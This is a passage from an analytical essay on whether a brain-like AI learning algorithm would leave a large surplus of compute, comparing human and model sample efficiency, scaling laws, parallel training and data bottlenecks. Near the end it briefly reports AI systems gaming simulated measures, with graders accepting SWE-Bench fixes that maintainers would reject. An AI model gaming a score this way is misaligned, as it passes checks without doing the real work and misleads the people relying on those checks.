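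People who are blind or deaf from birth are a better test than either calculation. In a comment on Knoche's post, Byrnes wrote that congenitally blind people and deafblind people are about as competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He recalled, without checking, that vision supplies more than 99% of all sensory data. On that figure, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most 2.4 × 10^13 bits, about a seventh of the information in the text corpus. Knoche thinks the other senses might together add as much as vision does, so a blind child would lose only half. Either way, a large cut in the data has no visible effect on general intelligence, so the quantity of sensory data cannot explain much. Having some sense through which to explore the world might still matter. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in well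 under 200 million words.

Another objection is that evolution was the brain's training run. Patel replies that the genome is too small, a point Byrnes also uses in his case for a simple core. Even at Patel's generous figure of 3 gigabytes, the genome could not hold the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Evolution could have shaped how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but the genome had no room for trillions of tokens' worth of knowledge.

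Knoche partly agrees. He thinks inborn rewards are part of the explanation and gives curiosity as the best example. Agent57, a program rewarded for reaching situations it had not seen before, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari video games in a test set. He adds that evolution took hundreds of millions of years of selection to produce human rewards, and that recreating them would take developers some computation too. But a developer would need to do that search only once. A reward function is a short program that takes almost no compute to run, so the search would not reduce the surplus left after somebody had found the algorithm.

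Knoche puts most weight on what learners already know when they start. In a 2018 experiment he cites, Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then disguised its parts so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and enemies looked like plain blocks. Hiding the main visual cues raised the time people took to finish from under two minutes to over twenty, and many resorted to memorizing moves. A commenter pointed to the reverse experiment, in which researchers gave a program built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it then learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. Byrnes objected that the program was not a neural network and so was little evidence about neural networks. The commenter replied that it showed where human efficiency comes from.

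These experiments make some of the more startling comparisons look misleading, such as a person's first two minutes on a game against a blank network's first million. But they don't weaken Patel's main figure, because the 200 million words cover the whole period in which a child learns most of that background knowledge.

Today's models also learn quickly once they know a great deal. Shown one example of an unfamiliar notation, or the documentation for new software, a leading model can usually use it straight away. Gwern mentions an experiment in which models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. He finds it puzzling that a network that learns so well from one book needs trillions of tokens to get started. A compute overhang depends on this initial learning, because the imagined algorithm starts with as little knowledge as a baby.

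### Practising in an imagined world

Knoche is most interested in saving data with a learned world model, a program that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A learner with a good world model can practise on its predictions, turning one real experience into many imagined ones. He thinks the brain does something like this and that leading language models mostly do not. These models practise on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check real answers with little compute.

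Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested such a learner on 26 Atari games, allowing it 100,000 moves in each, or about two hours of real-time play. Their program learns to compress each screen into a short description and to predict how an action will change it. Before a move, it searches through sequences of imagined actions. It also revisits its old games and uses its improved model to re-estimate how good each position was.

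On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, the program averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. MuZero, which Byrnes calls the closest thing yet to brain-like AI, averaged 0.56 after the same two hours.

Two games, *Breakout* and *Demon Attack*, account for more than 40% of the average, so it overstates how well the program plays overall. The program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games and fell far below it on some of the others.

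| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| *Asterix* | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| *Seaquest* | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| *Freeway* | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The failures are mostly games in which a player has to explore for a long time, or wait, before scoring. Knoche attributes them to missing background knowledge, since a person who sees a detective in a car has some idea of what to do next. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how a machine could acquire that knowledge from one lifetime of experience.

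Experienced Minecraft players can find a diamond in about 20 minutes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built the first program to do it without human examples. It took up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's normal twenty steps a second. The comparison favors the humans, because experienced players have already spent many hours learning the game.

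*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned a simulation of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside it, without playing the real game during training. It was the first program to reach diamonds this way, and it clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI program that had used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the keys players had pressed.

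Dreamer 4 used a lot of computation to learn from those hours. Its developers trained models of 2 billion parameters on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each a little under half as fast as an H100. A brain at Carlsmith's central estimate would do about 9 × 10^21 FLOP in 2,500 hours. The largest of these clusters could do that in a little over five hours at its rated speed, so any longer run at that speed would have used more computation per hour of experience than a brain does, to learn one game.

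Even so, better planning algorithms have reduced both the compute and the data that world models need. On simulated robot tasks, Wang's group got better results with 8 imagined sequences per decision than an earlier search method got with 50. Another method had to predict 9,216 imagined states per decision to match the group's scores on one set of tasks, while the group's own method predicted 32.

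### Getting more from the same text

Language-model developers have had little reason to use less text, because more was always available. The simplest way to use less is to train on the same text several times. Knoche reports that, for up to four passes, repeating text lowers a model's errors on new text almost as much as training on the same amount of fresh text. Four passes over one book take as much computation as one pass over four books, so a developer can get nearly the same result with a quarter of the text and no extra computation.

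Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a 2025 method from Yang and colleagues, takes extra compute. They found pairs of similar documents in a body of text, trained a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first, and used it to produce new documents on the same themes. They then trained models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on the original and new documents together. These did better than models trained only on repeats of the original text, and at answering questions they achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. The extra compute went into finding the pairs, training the document-writing model and generating the new documents.

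Developers can sometimes save both data and compute. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) warmed up their models on patterns on a grid before training them on language. Each pattern develops according to its own simple rule, which a model has to work out to predict the next part. After only 164 million tokens of these patterns, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters reached a given level of performance on language up to 1.6 times faster and ended up to 6% better. The patterns even worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of good ordinary text, which took more computation.

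Knoche accepts that this result improves both data and compute efficiency. He expects such easy gains to run out, after which each further saving in data will require more compute. That may be right about refinements to today's methods, but his forecast assumes that no quite different method exists, which is the point in dispute. The known gains, such as a 1.6-fold speed-up, are also small compared with the missing factor of 100,000 or more.

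### What a bigger model can save

Knoche's remaining explanation is that the brain is larger than current models. A large model learns more from each token than a small one, and a brain has around 150 trillion synapses. He compares that with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times larger if one synapse counts as one parameter.

The research behind the Chinchilla correction makes it possible to work out how much size can save. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

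L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a bigger model only by using less text. At the best split, a small change in either direction makes no difference, which happens when

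a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term is then b/a = 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the text term, and the two together are 1.82 times the text term. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large while the loss stays the same. The size term disappears, so the text term can grow to 1.82 times its old value. The text term shrinks only slowly as text is added, in proportion to 1/D^0.28, so the amount of text can fall by a factor of

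(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

An infinitely large model would therefore still need almost an eighth of the text. The constants E, A and B drop out, and so does the size of the original model. Finite models save less, and the bill rises quickly:

| Size of model | Text needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times larger | 1/3.7 | 2.7 times more |
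| 100 times larger | 1/6.0 | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times larger | 1/7.3 | 140 times more |
| Infinite | 1/8.5 | Infinite |

By this formula, the 15-fold advantage that Knoche attributes to the brain would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 4.2. Patel rounds the limit to a factor of ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve from today's models.

The argument from size also fails with other fits and other data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a limit of 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the original advice on balancing model size and the amount of text, which implies that the two exponents are nearly equal. If both are 0.35, the limit is 7.2.

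*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) shows that the formula is inaccurate when a model is very large or very small for the amount of text it is trained on, because the two terms affect each other. Its version raises the sum of the two terms to a power. The derivation above still holds, since the sum inside the power still has to stay the same. With the paper's exponents, the limit is between 2.6 and 8.6, depending on the data.

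All these formulas describe models with far more data per parameter than the brain gets per synapse. Hoffmann's group recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, while a person gets one word for every half a million synapses. The little evidence from models with less data per parameter does not favour simply making models larger. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the formula could not match them. These runs had the least text for their size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute.

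One of Patel's readers made a better objection, that loss is not the skill people care about. A slightly lower loss might take a model past a threshold beyond which it learns new tasks from far fewer examples. The gap between small and large models on ARC-AGI-3 looks a little like this. Conversely, Gwern notes that even small language models seem to predict text better than people do, so a person would do badly on the test that models need so much data to do well on.

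Developers can also change the way they train. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fixed the amount of text and tested how good a model could get with unlimited computation. Its main experiment used 200 million tokens, about what Patel allows a person. The recipe repeated the text, enlarged the model, discouraged it from memorizing and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. At its theoretical best, this matched an ordinary recipe that had 5.17 times as much text. Applied to mathematical text added later in training, the same methods reduced the amount of text needed 17.5-fold. The group of models could also be compressed into a single model an eighth of the size that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so a developer who trains this way does not have to run the whole group each time the model is used.

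This is the experiment that fits the third view best, with unlimited compute exchanged for data. It closes a factor of five.

### More work on each word, less work in all

Knoche's evidence mostly shows that learning more from each example takes more computation per example. Whether any compute is left over depends on the total, which is the number of examples multiplied by the computation done on each. The total can fall even when computation per example rises, and the brain seems to be such a case.

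If a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP and includes 200 million words, the brain does about 5 × 10^15 FLOP for each word. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 20 to 100 trillion tokens does between 10^12 and 5 × 10^12 per token. So the brain does 1,000 to 5,000 times as much work on each word, much as Knoche would predict, and its total is still a hundred times smaller, because it needs so few words. (The rest of the child's experience comes free in this sum, since the brain's total already covers everything it does.)

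Knoche's conclusion therefore also requires either that a brain does far more than 10^15 FLOP/s of useful computation, or that chips would need far more computation to do the same work. He offers some evidence for the first possibility, a 2021 finding by Beniaguev and colleagues that closely imitating one cortical neuron took a network of five to eight layers. But he doubts how much of that complexity is useful, and Carlsmith's range already allows for some of it. The surplus within a frontier run disappears only at the top of that range.

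Even a very large network takes relatively little compute to train if there is little data. By Hoffmann's rule of 6 × N × D, one pass of a network with 10^14 parameters over 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a developer with 10^26 FLOP could make more than 800 passes. If a learner of that size also needed Patel's hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory experience, a single pass would take 10^26 FLOP or more. The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on how much of what a child sees and hears it needs in order to learn, and the evidence from blind people suggests the smaller amount. Developers can't build such a learner today because no known method makes a network that size learn well from so little data.

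Gwern has proposed a way to train networks that he expects would save both data and computation. A small network trained on arithmetic often memorizes its examples first and fails on new ones, but if training goes on long enough, it sometimes learns the general rule and gets new ones right. He suspects that today's large models settle too early into memorized solutions. He would train a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on a small and carefully chosen body of text. Training would adjust the parameters in large steps that rise and fall in size, to keep the network from settling into a memorized solution. The network would perform badly until late in training and remember little of what it had read, which he thinks makes it more like a child than current language models are.

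Gwern himself rates the idea "unlikely". It would also require the network to learn in a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, so adding more GPUs would hardly speed up training. Chips that finish a single step very quickly would help more. If human-like learning works this way, training could take months even with plenty of spare compute.

### Byrnes's replies

Knoche's post was partly an answer to Byrnes, who had expected a single gaming card to be enough. Byrnes replied in the comments that sample efficiency is not his main reason for thinking that training will take little compute. He starts from how much computation the brain does, and the calculation above shows why that is the stronger starting point.

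He agreed that comparing a teenager's 30 hours behind the wheel with Waymo's data is unfair, because the teenager has lived for years already. But he argued that no existing general learning algorithm could match the teenager even with equal data, meaning the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a car. He reasoned that somebody would have tried this, because it would be much easier than what the self-driving companies have done.

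Knoche disagreed that it would be easy. He gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. The model would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla, which he thinks is one of the main reasons nobody sells one. He agreed that some ideas are still missing and expected the missing part to require more compute "of some form", though he said he might lack the imagination to see an alternative. However, a car's computer only limits which models the car can run. Somebody with a data centre could train an enlarged version without fitting it into a car, but nobody has shown one that drives.

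The two also disagreed about replay. Knoche counts imagined and repeated experience as a way to be sample-efficient. Byrnes pointed to AlphaZero, which played about 40 million games against itself. If it had learned the rules from only 100 real games and played the rest in its head, he would still think 40 million was the number that mattered. He also argued that a person going over yesterday's conversation is not paying attention to anything else, so replay takes up time that could have gone to new experience. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real life, which Byrnes found implausible.

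The dispute over replay hardly matters for the overhang. The lifetime anchor covers every second of a brain's activity, including sleep, so its 10^24 FLOP already include any rehearsal. A machine that copied the method would have to rehearse too, but that would not add to the total.

Byrnes conceded that one explanation on Knoche's side is coherent. It holds that brains resemble language models with 100 trillion parameters, which would explain both why they learn from so little data and why nobody has matched them. He rejected it partly because of his argument about imitation, and partly because brains keep learning throughout life and the cortex's circuits look nothing like a Transformer's layers.

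### What would be left over

The positions imply very different amounts of compute. The table compares each with a 100-day run on Colossus 2 at 30% utilization, which is about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Position | Compute to train one human-level learner | Number that fit in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: at most a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 190,000 |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^24 FLOP | 3,800 |
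| Knoche's minimum: at least 1,000 times what a gaming card can do | about 10^25 FLOP | 380 |
| Knoche's expectation: more than today's frontier runs | over 10^26 FLOP | under 38 |

The third row assumes that the card is an RTX 4090 and runs at full speed for a year. Knoche gives only the ratio, as a lower bound.

Even Knoche's larger figure does not remove the overhang entirely. A learner that took 10^26 FLOP would need as much compute as a typical frontier training run, but the largest data centre could supply dozens of times that in 100 days. A small group with a few chips could not train such a learner, which contradicts the part of Byrnes's forecast that Knoche most disputes. The data centre's surplus would disappear only if human-level learning needed nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and Knoche's evidence does not support any particular number that high.

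Patel's argument alone is not enough to determine the size of the overhang. A learner on a different curve would need less data, but he does not estimate how much compute it would use.

Knoche is much less confident about how much compute a trained model needs to run. A finished model can be far smaller than the system that produced it, and he thinks one of human ability might well fit on a gaming card. It would have trouble improving there, because continued learning would also need the replay, the planning and the imagined practice. On his view, even if training took a lot of compute, the model's owner could still run an enormous number of workers, provided they mostly used what they already knew. If learning on the job took nine times as much compute as the job itself, Colossus 2 could run 150,000 human-speed workers instead of 1.5 million.

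## What compute beyond one lifetime of learning would add

A developer that found the algorithm while holding enough spare compute for thousands of lifetimes of learning could train one learner faster, run many copies of it, build a larger network, give a learner more experience than any person gets, or pool what many copies learn.

Running copies is the surest use of extra compute because it needs no further discovery. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person with a learning disability so severe that he has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to educate him, since he could then work on only one project at a time. A company can afford an AI that learns this badly because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. But copying doesn't make any single copy more able, as other uses of compute might, and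 ten thousand average chemists may never have the idea that one outstanding chemist would.

### Living a childhood in parallel

If 1,000 machines divided a billion seconds of experience among them and each ran at human speed, they would finish in a million seconds, or about twelve days. This works only if the order of the experiences doesn't matter. A child learns to count before she learns to multiply, and what she learns from a history book at fifteen depends on what she read at ten. If most learning builds on earlier learning in this way, 1,000 machines can train 1,000 separate learners but can't finish training any one of them much sooner.

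A developer can also speed up a single learner by spreading it over more chips. Byrnes's 2021 estimate of 140 days for a whole upbringing is equivalent to about 80 seconds of experience per second. An AI Impacts comparison made that speed look optimistic. It rated the brain on a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many connections of a huge random network a machine can follow each second, and the best machines of 2015 fell slightly short of a brain running in real time. Byrnes answered that the benchmark mostly tests traffic between chips, while most of the brain's connections are short. If a brain were divided among 400 chips, each would cover a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals would stay within one cube. He estimated that the traffic between chips would be roughly a thousandth of what the benchmark implies.

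A commenter on his post thought the speed of one learner hardly mattered. AlphaZero trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at an unremarkable pace of perhaps a twentieth of a second per move. One game gives only a rough indication of how the network should change, and averaging over many games makes it more reliable. A developer can usefully average more examples when the mix of tasks is more complicated, so the commenter expected a general AI to use all the parallel hardware anyone had. A 2021 experiment had trained an image classifier in 3,000 steps that each used every training image, instead of the usual 117,000 steps on small batches. With enough chips, such a run could finish 39 times sooner.

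Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about ten copies of a model as developed as an eight-year-old's brain. Each copy spends an hour on something different, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether a developer could then combine what they all learned into one model that is as good as if it had done all ten things in turn. He expected machine-learning engineers to say that they do this all the time, and biologists to call it science fiction. His own view was in between. He thought it might work if the subjects were different enough and the copies merged and split again often enough, but some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation.

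The commenter objected that biology provides no evidence here. Animals can't split and merge, so evolution had no reason to favour a learning method that allowed it, and the brain's method might allow it anyway. For example, someone facing a maze of swinging blades would benefit from watching as many other people as possible run through it first. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help, but didn't know whether it could reduce thirty years of learning to fifteen, five or two. He had assumed in his 140-day estimate that it couldn't help at all.

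Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, called Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in order and n machines split the rest,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n).

The table applies it to thirty years of experience and 1,000 copies, each running 80 times faster than a person, and leaves out the time spent merging.

| Share that must happen in order | Speed-up from 1,000 copies | Experience each copy goes through | Training time |
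|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | None | 30 years | 140 days |
| One half | 2 | 15 years | 70 days |
| One sixth | 6 | 5 years | 23 days |
| One fifteenth | 15 | 2 years | 9 days |
| One hundredth | 91 | 4 months | 1.5 days |

School mathematics has to be learned in about as strict an order as any subject. Fifteen years of it, at five hours a week and forty weeks a year, takes 3,000 hours, which is less than 2% of a person's waking hours over thirty years. If that were the longest sequence in an education, 1,000 copies learning in parallel could speed up the whole education more than fifty-fold. Other sequences may be longer, though. Nobody knows how much of what a toddler learns about seeing, moving and talking has to come in order, and practice in one subject probably helps with others in ways that class hours don't capture.

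Another commenter objected that the brain learns quickly from one experience at a time, and neuroscientists don't know how. Part of the benefit of running copies in parallel comes from averaging out noise, so an algorithm that already got nearly everything out of each experience would gain less from parallel copies. Its copies would help mainly by having different experiences.

### Merging what the copies learn

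In the comments on the 2024 forum post that estimated 1.2 million copies, Gwern and a sceptic argued over whether copies can combine what they have learned. The post predicted that identical copies would work together better than people do, because all of them could receive any training that improved one. The sceptic doubted this because training a model further on one task slightly worsens its performance on others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. On the sceptic's view, a million copies trained on a million tasks could not be merged into one model that was good at everything.

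Gwern replied that every large training run already merges separately trained copies. Each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to calculate parameter changes. The system adds up these changes and sends the total to every copy. This works on 100,000 GPUs, even when some copies are slightly out of date. It works so well that people speak of "an" AlphaZero when they mean 512 or more instances.

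The sceptic answered that those copies all learn from similar data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained only on the 20 terabytes of DNA sequences in the GenBank database should predict DNA better than a model of the same size that also had to learn from 14 terabytes of computer code. A model can store only a limited amount of information; seven billion 32-bit numbers, for example, can hold at most 28 gigabytes. Training fills that space with whatever reduces the average error most. A rule about how often "crying" or "sobbing" follows the word "literally" in texts from different decades saves about 3 × 10^-10 bits per word. If DNA makes up only 1% of the data, a model will learn many such rules before it learns a striking fact about mammalian genomes. The sceptic therefore expected developers to do better with specialised models, which could no longer share every improvement.

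Gwern did not think specialisation was clearly better, and pointed out that copies within each specialised family could still share what they learned. The argument about room also looks weaker for a learner the size of a brain. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores between 10 and 100 gigabytes of knowledge, so a network of 100 terabytes could hold a thousand lifetimes of it even if no two lifetimes overlapped. (Cannell would object that a learner needs far more storage than its knowledge takes up.)

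In Gwern's scheme, millions of copies do ordinary work and download small updates in their spare moments. Every few tens of thousands of steps, a copy comes across something new or hard and sends a few kilobytes of text about it to a central group of a few thousand GPUs, which trains on these reports and keeps sending out improved versions. No copy is more than a few hours out of date. The post describes a similar scheme, with a round of training perhaps every hour. A copy that searched a dead end could report the result in a sentence, so the others wouldn't need to repeat its training. Gwern did not propose sending copies off to a thousand different jobs for a year and then combining them, and his examples don't show that this would work, because they all involve copies that merge constantly.

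How much experience could be pooled this way depends on the serial problem. Suppose the central learner has to take its experiences one at a time and runs 80 times faster than a person. If Colossus 2 ran 1.5 million human-speed workers, they would go through 1.5 million hours of experience every hour, and the learner could absorb only 80 of them. It would have to choose the most instructive hour out of about every 19,000. Written reports would help, since an hour's lesson often fits into a paragraph, but one learner would still have to read the reports of 1.5 million workers. If copies of a brain-like learner can merge as today's models do, this limit doesn't apply.

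### More experience or a bigger network

Patel has predicted that an AI that learns on the job as people do, and combines the experience of all its copies across the economy, could set off an intelligence explosion without further progress in algorithms (passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). He later allowed for diminishing returns. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) writes that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

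Experience beyond one lifetime is worth most in fields where rare cases matter, such as medicine. A doctor who sees 25 different patients a day, 250 days a year, for forty years will see 250,000 patients, so she has only about a one-in-five chance of ever seeing a disease that affects one person in a million. A learner with the experience of a thousand such careers would have seen about 250 cases, but it would be no better than an experienced doctor at recognising a cold.

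The formula that Hoffmann's group fitted to language models implies that using the same compute on a larger network would be a waste. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats the brain as a network with 10^14 parameters that sees one data point a second for thirty years, or 10^9 in all. That is one data point for every 100,000 parameters, far below the 20 per parameter that Hoffmann's group recommended. Putting those numbers into the formula gives the following losses, excluding the part that no model can remove.

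| Learner | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, one lifetime | 0.007 | 1.240 | 1.247 |
| Network 1,000 times larger, one lifetime | 0.001 | 1.240 | 1.241 |
| Network the size of the brain, 1,000 lifetimes | 0.007 | 0.179 | 0.186 |

Using about 1,000 times the compute to enlarge the network removes half a percent of the loss, while using it to add experience removes 85%.

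The brain almost certainly doesn't follow this formula, though. It implies that a network of about 250 million parameters could match the brain after 8 billion data points, using 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had six times as many parameters and could barely stay on topic for a page. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may scale quite differently, and they allow the reduction in compute to be as low as a factor of 10.

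The result also depends on what counts as a data point. Participants in an earlier forum discussion noted that neurons can fire a few hundred times a second, so a lifetime might contain nearly 10^12 passes through the network. Counting all sensory signals gives about 10^16 data points, which would be plenty for the brain's 10^14 synapses, so a larger network would be worth having.

Human evolution also suggests that larger brains help, since people have brains about three times as large as chimpanzees' and can do far more. But people have longer childhoods too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of brain size from that of childhood length.

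Estimates of what the extra compute would add differ widely. Greenblatt expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations of skill around the level of top humans. At that rate, the 3,800 lifetimes in a 100-day run on Colossus 2 would add 4.3 standard deviations, enough to raise an average learner to the level of about one person in 100,000. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that doubling the compute of a human lifetime adds about 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations. By that estimate, 3,800 lifetimes would add nearly 24 standard deviations, far outside the range where IQ is meaningful. Greenblatt's figure comes from reasoning about AI training, while Davidson and Houlden's comes from differences between people. Neither is based on a machine that learns like a brain, so the same surplus could produce a gifted specialist or something with no human equivalent.

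### How far learning could go beyond the brain

A human lifetime of learning is a convenient benchmark, but it may not be the best that physics allows. Davidson and Houlden list ways a learner could outperform the brain and estimate a range for each.

| Source of the gain | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Enough experience for the size of the network | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Only relevant material, at all hours | 3 | 10 |
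| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 | 10 |
| All of them multiplied together | about 7,000 | about 10^14 |

Some of these entries are easy to picture. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day learning relevant things, while a machine could spend twenty-four. The brain's signals travel slowly through three-dimensional tissue, and each synapse adjusts using only local information, while a computer can adjust a whole network at once. The brain also can't reuse the same connections in several places, as Transformers do. Evolution leaves bad designs in place, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it began. Davidson and Houlden say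 that other entries are close to guesses.

Multiplying the high estimates gives about 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 4 to 10 because 14 seemed extreme to them and they suspected they had counted some gains twice. One reader was less sure that 14 was too high, since the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, which left them more room to improve than a learner already as good as a brain.

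The main weakness of the sum seems to be double counting. Removing irrelevant material is one way of improving the material, and a brain free of its physical constraints would presumably use a better learning algorithm. Communication between copies makes a team more capable but doesn't help any single copy learn from less data. The largest entry depends on the formula that equates a 250-million-parameter network with a brain. Without that entry, the high total falls from 14 orders of magnitude to 9, and the low total falls to a factor of about 700.

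*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an earlier and rougher note, drew a different objection. It allowed 13 orders of magnitude of software progress, eight of them above the brain. One reader called this implausible, arguing that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has had a very long time to perfect the first couple of years of that, so better schooling would hardly reduce the total. Another replied that humans are probably still far from the best that evolution could do.

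If the first reader is right that one year in thirty can't be improved, training a human-level learner would take at least a thirtieth of a lifetime's compute, which limits savings. Davidson and Houlden's range instead describes how much more able a learner could become on one lifetime's compute, and they expect much less room for savings. Past progress is a poor guide to their range because the available measurements are also of savings. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and found no gains much larger than that, but nobody seems to have measured how much better a model developers can now train on GPT-2's original budget.

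The low end of the range, a factor of 10,000, is more than the 3,800 lifetimes that the largest data centre could supply in 100 days. Better learning methods could therefore add more than the whole hardware surplus. But the chips would be ready as soon as somebody found the algorithm, while researchers or their AIs would still have to discover each of these improvements.

### Practice that a data centre lacks

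Compute for more lifetimes of learning is useful only if there is enough material to learn from. Text is plentiful, since Patel's figures imply that today's training texts already contain at least 100,000 people's worth of words, but material to practise on is scarcer. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that AI companies don't have the data their models would need for it.

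Most writing about a job describes the work but doesn't record how anyone did it. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For other jobs, Reed compares training on text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game *Dominion* but isn't great at playing it. He doubts that better learning would help, because even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

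He also doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so an AI that practises in a simulation can improve its score without getting better at the real task. Human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the programming fixes that automatic graders accepted on a test called SWE-Bench. Some information, such as whether customers will like a new product, doesn't exist until somebody acts. Reed gives the example of the board game *Twilight Imperium*, which takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plans stop matching the game within about five minutes.

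Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies to this kind of argument. Forethought agrees that a trained network transfers badly (for example, one that has learned chess is no use at Go), but argues that a learning algorithm transfers well. AlphaZero mastered both games with the same algorithm. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people use it to study string theory. A company could therefore develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. If the method worked on those, it would probably work in a warehouse or a law firm too.

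Forethought has the stronger argument on this point, because the scenario assumes a human-like learner, which can learn a trade as an apprentice does. Reed argues that researchers shut in a data centre could not design such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on, but that objection concerns whether the algorithm will be found. Models have also become much better at unfamiliar games since Reed wrote in May 2026. Their scores on *ARC-AGI-3* rose from under 8% in July to 79% in November, although they may have practised on many similar games.

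The learner would still need experience from real workplaces. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give an AI about 300 years of experience. Companies may refuse because their know-how keeps them in business. In Forethought's example, three firms supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and make $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry's profits would rise to $9. If only two did, profits would reach $5, but the third firm could demand $4 of that because the others would still need it. Each firm therefore has a reason to hold out. An AI company could get around this by training a separate model for each firm and promising not to use it elsewhere, though learning would be slower. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of an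 intelligence explosion inside the data centre.

Reed expects it to take several years longer. In an interview for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing the work aloud and answering an AI's questions. He thought the company would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and engineers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Sceptics in the article also point out that self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, while AlphaZero trained in hours.

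The slow development of self-driving cars is weaker evidence than it seems, because their systems learn far less efficiently than a teenager does. A learner that needed only 20 hours of practice could get them in a weekend. However, part of the delay came from safety, since a company can't let its cars crash thousands of times so that the system can learn. A more efficient learner would need fewer crashes, but the public would still want proof that it was safe.

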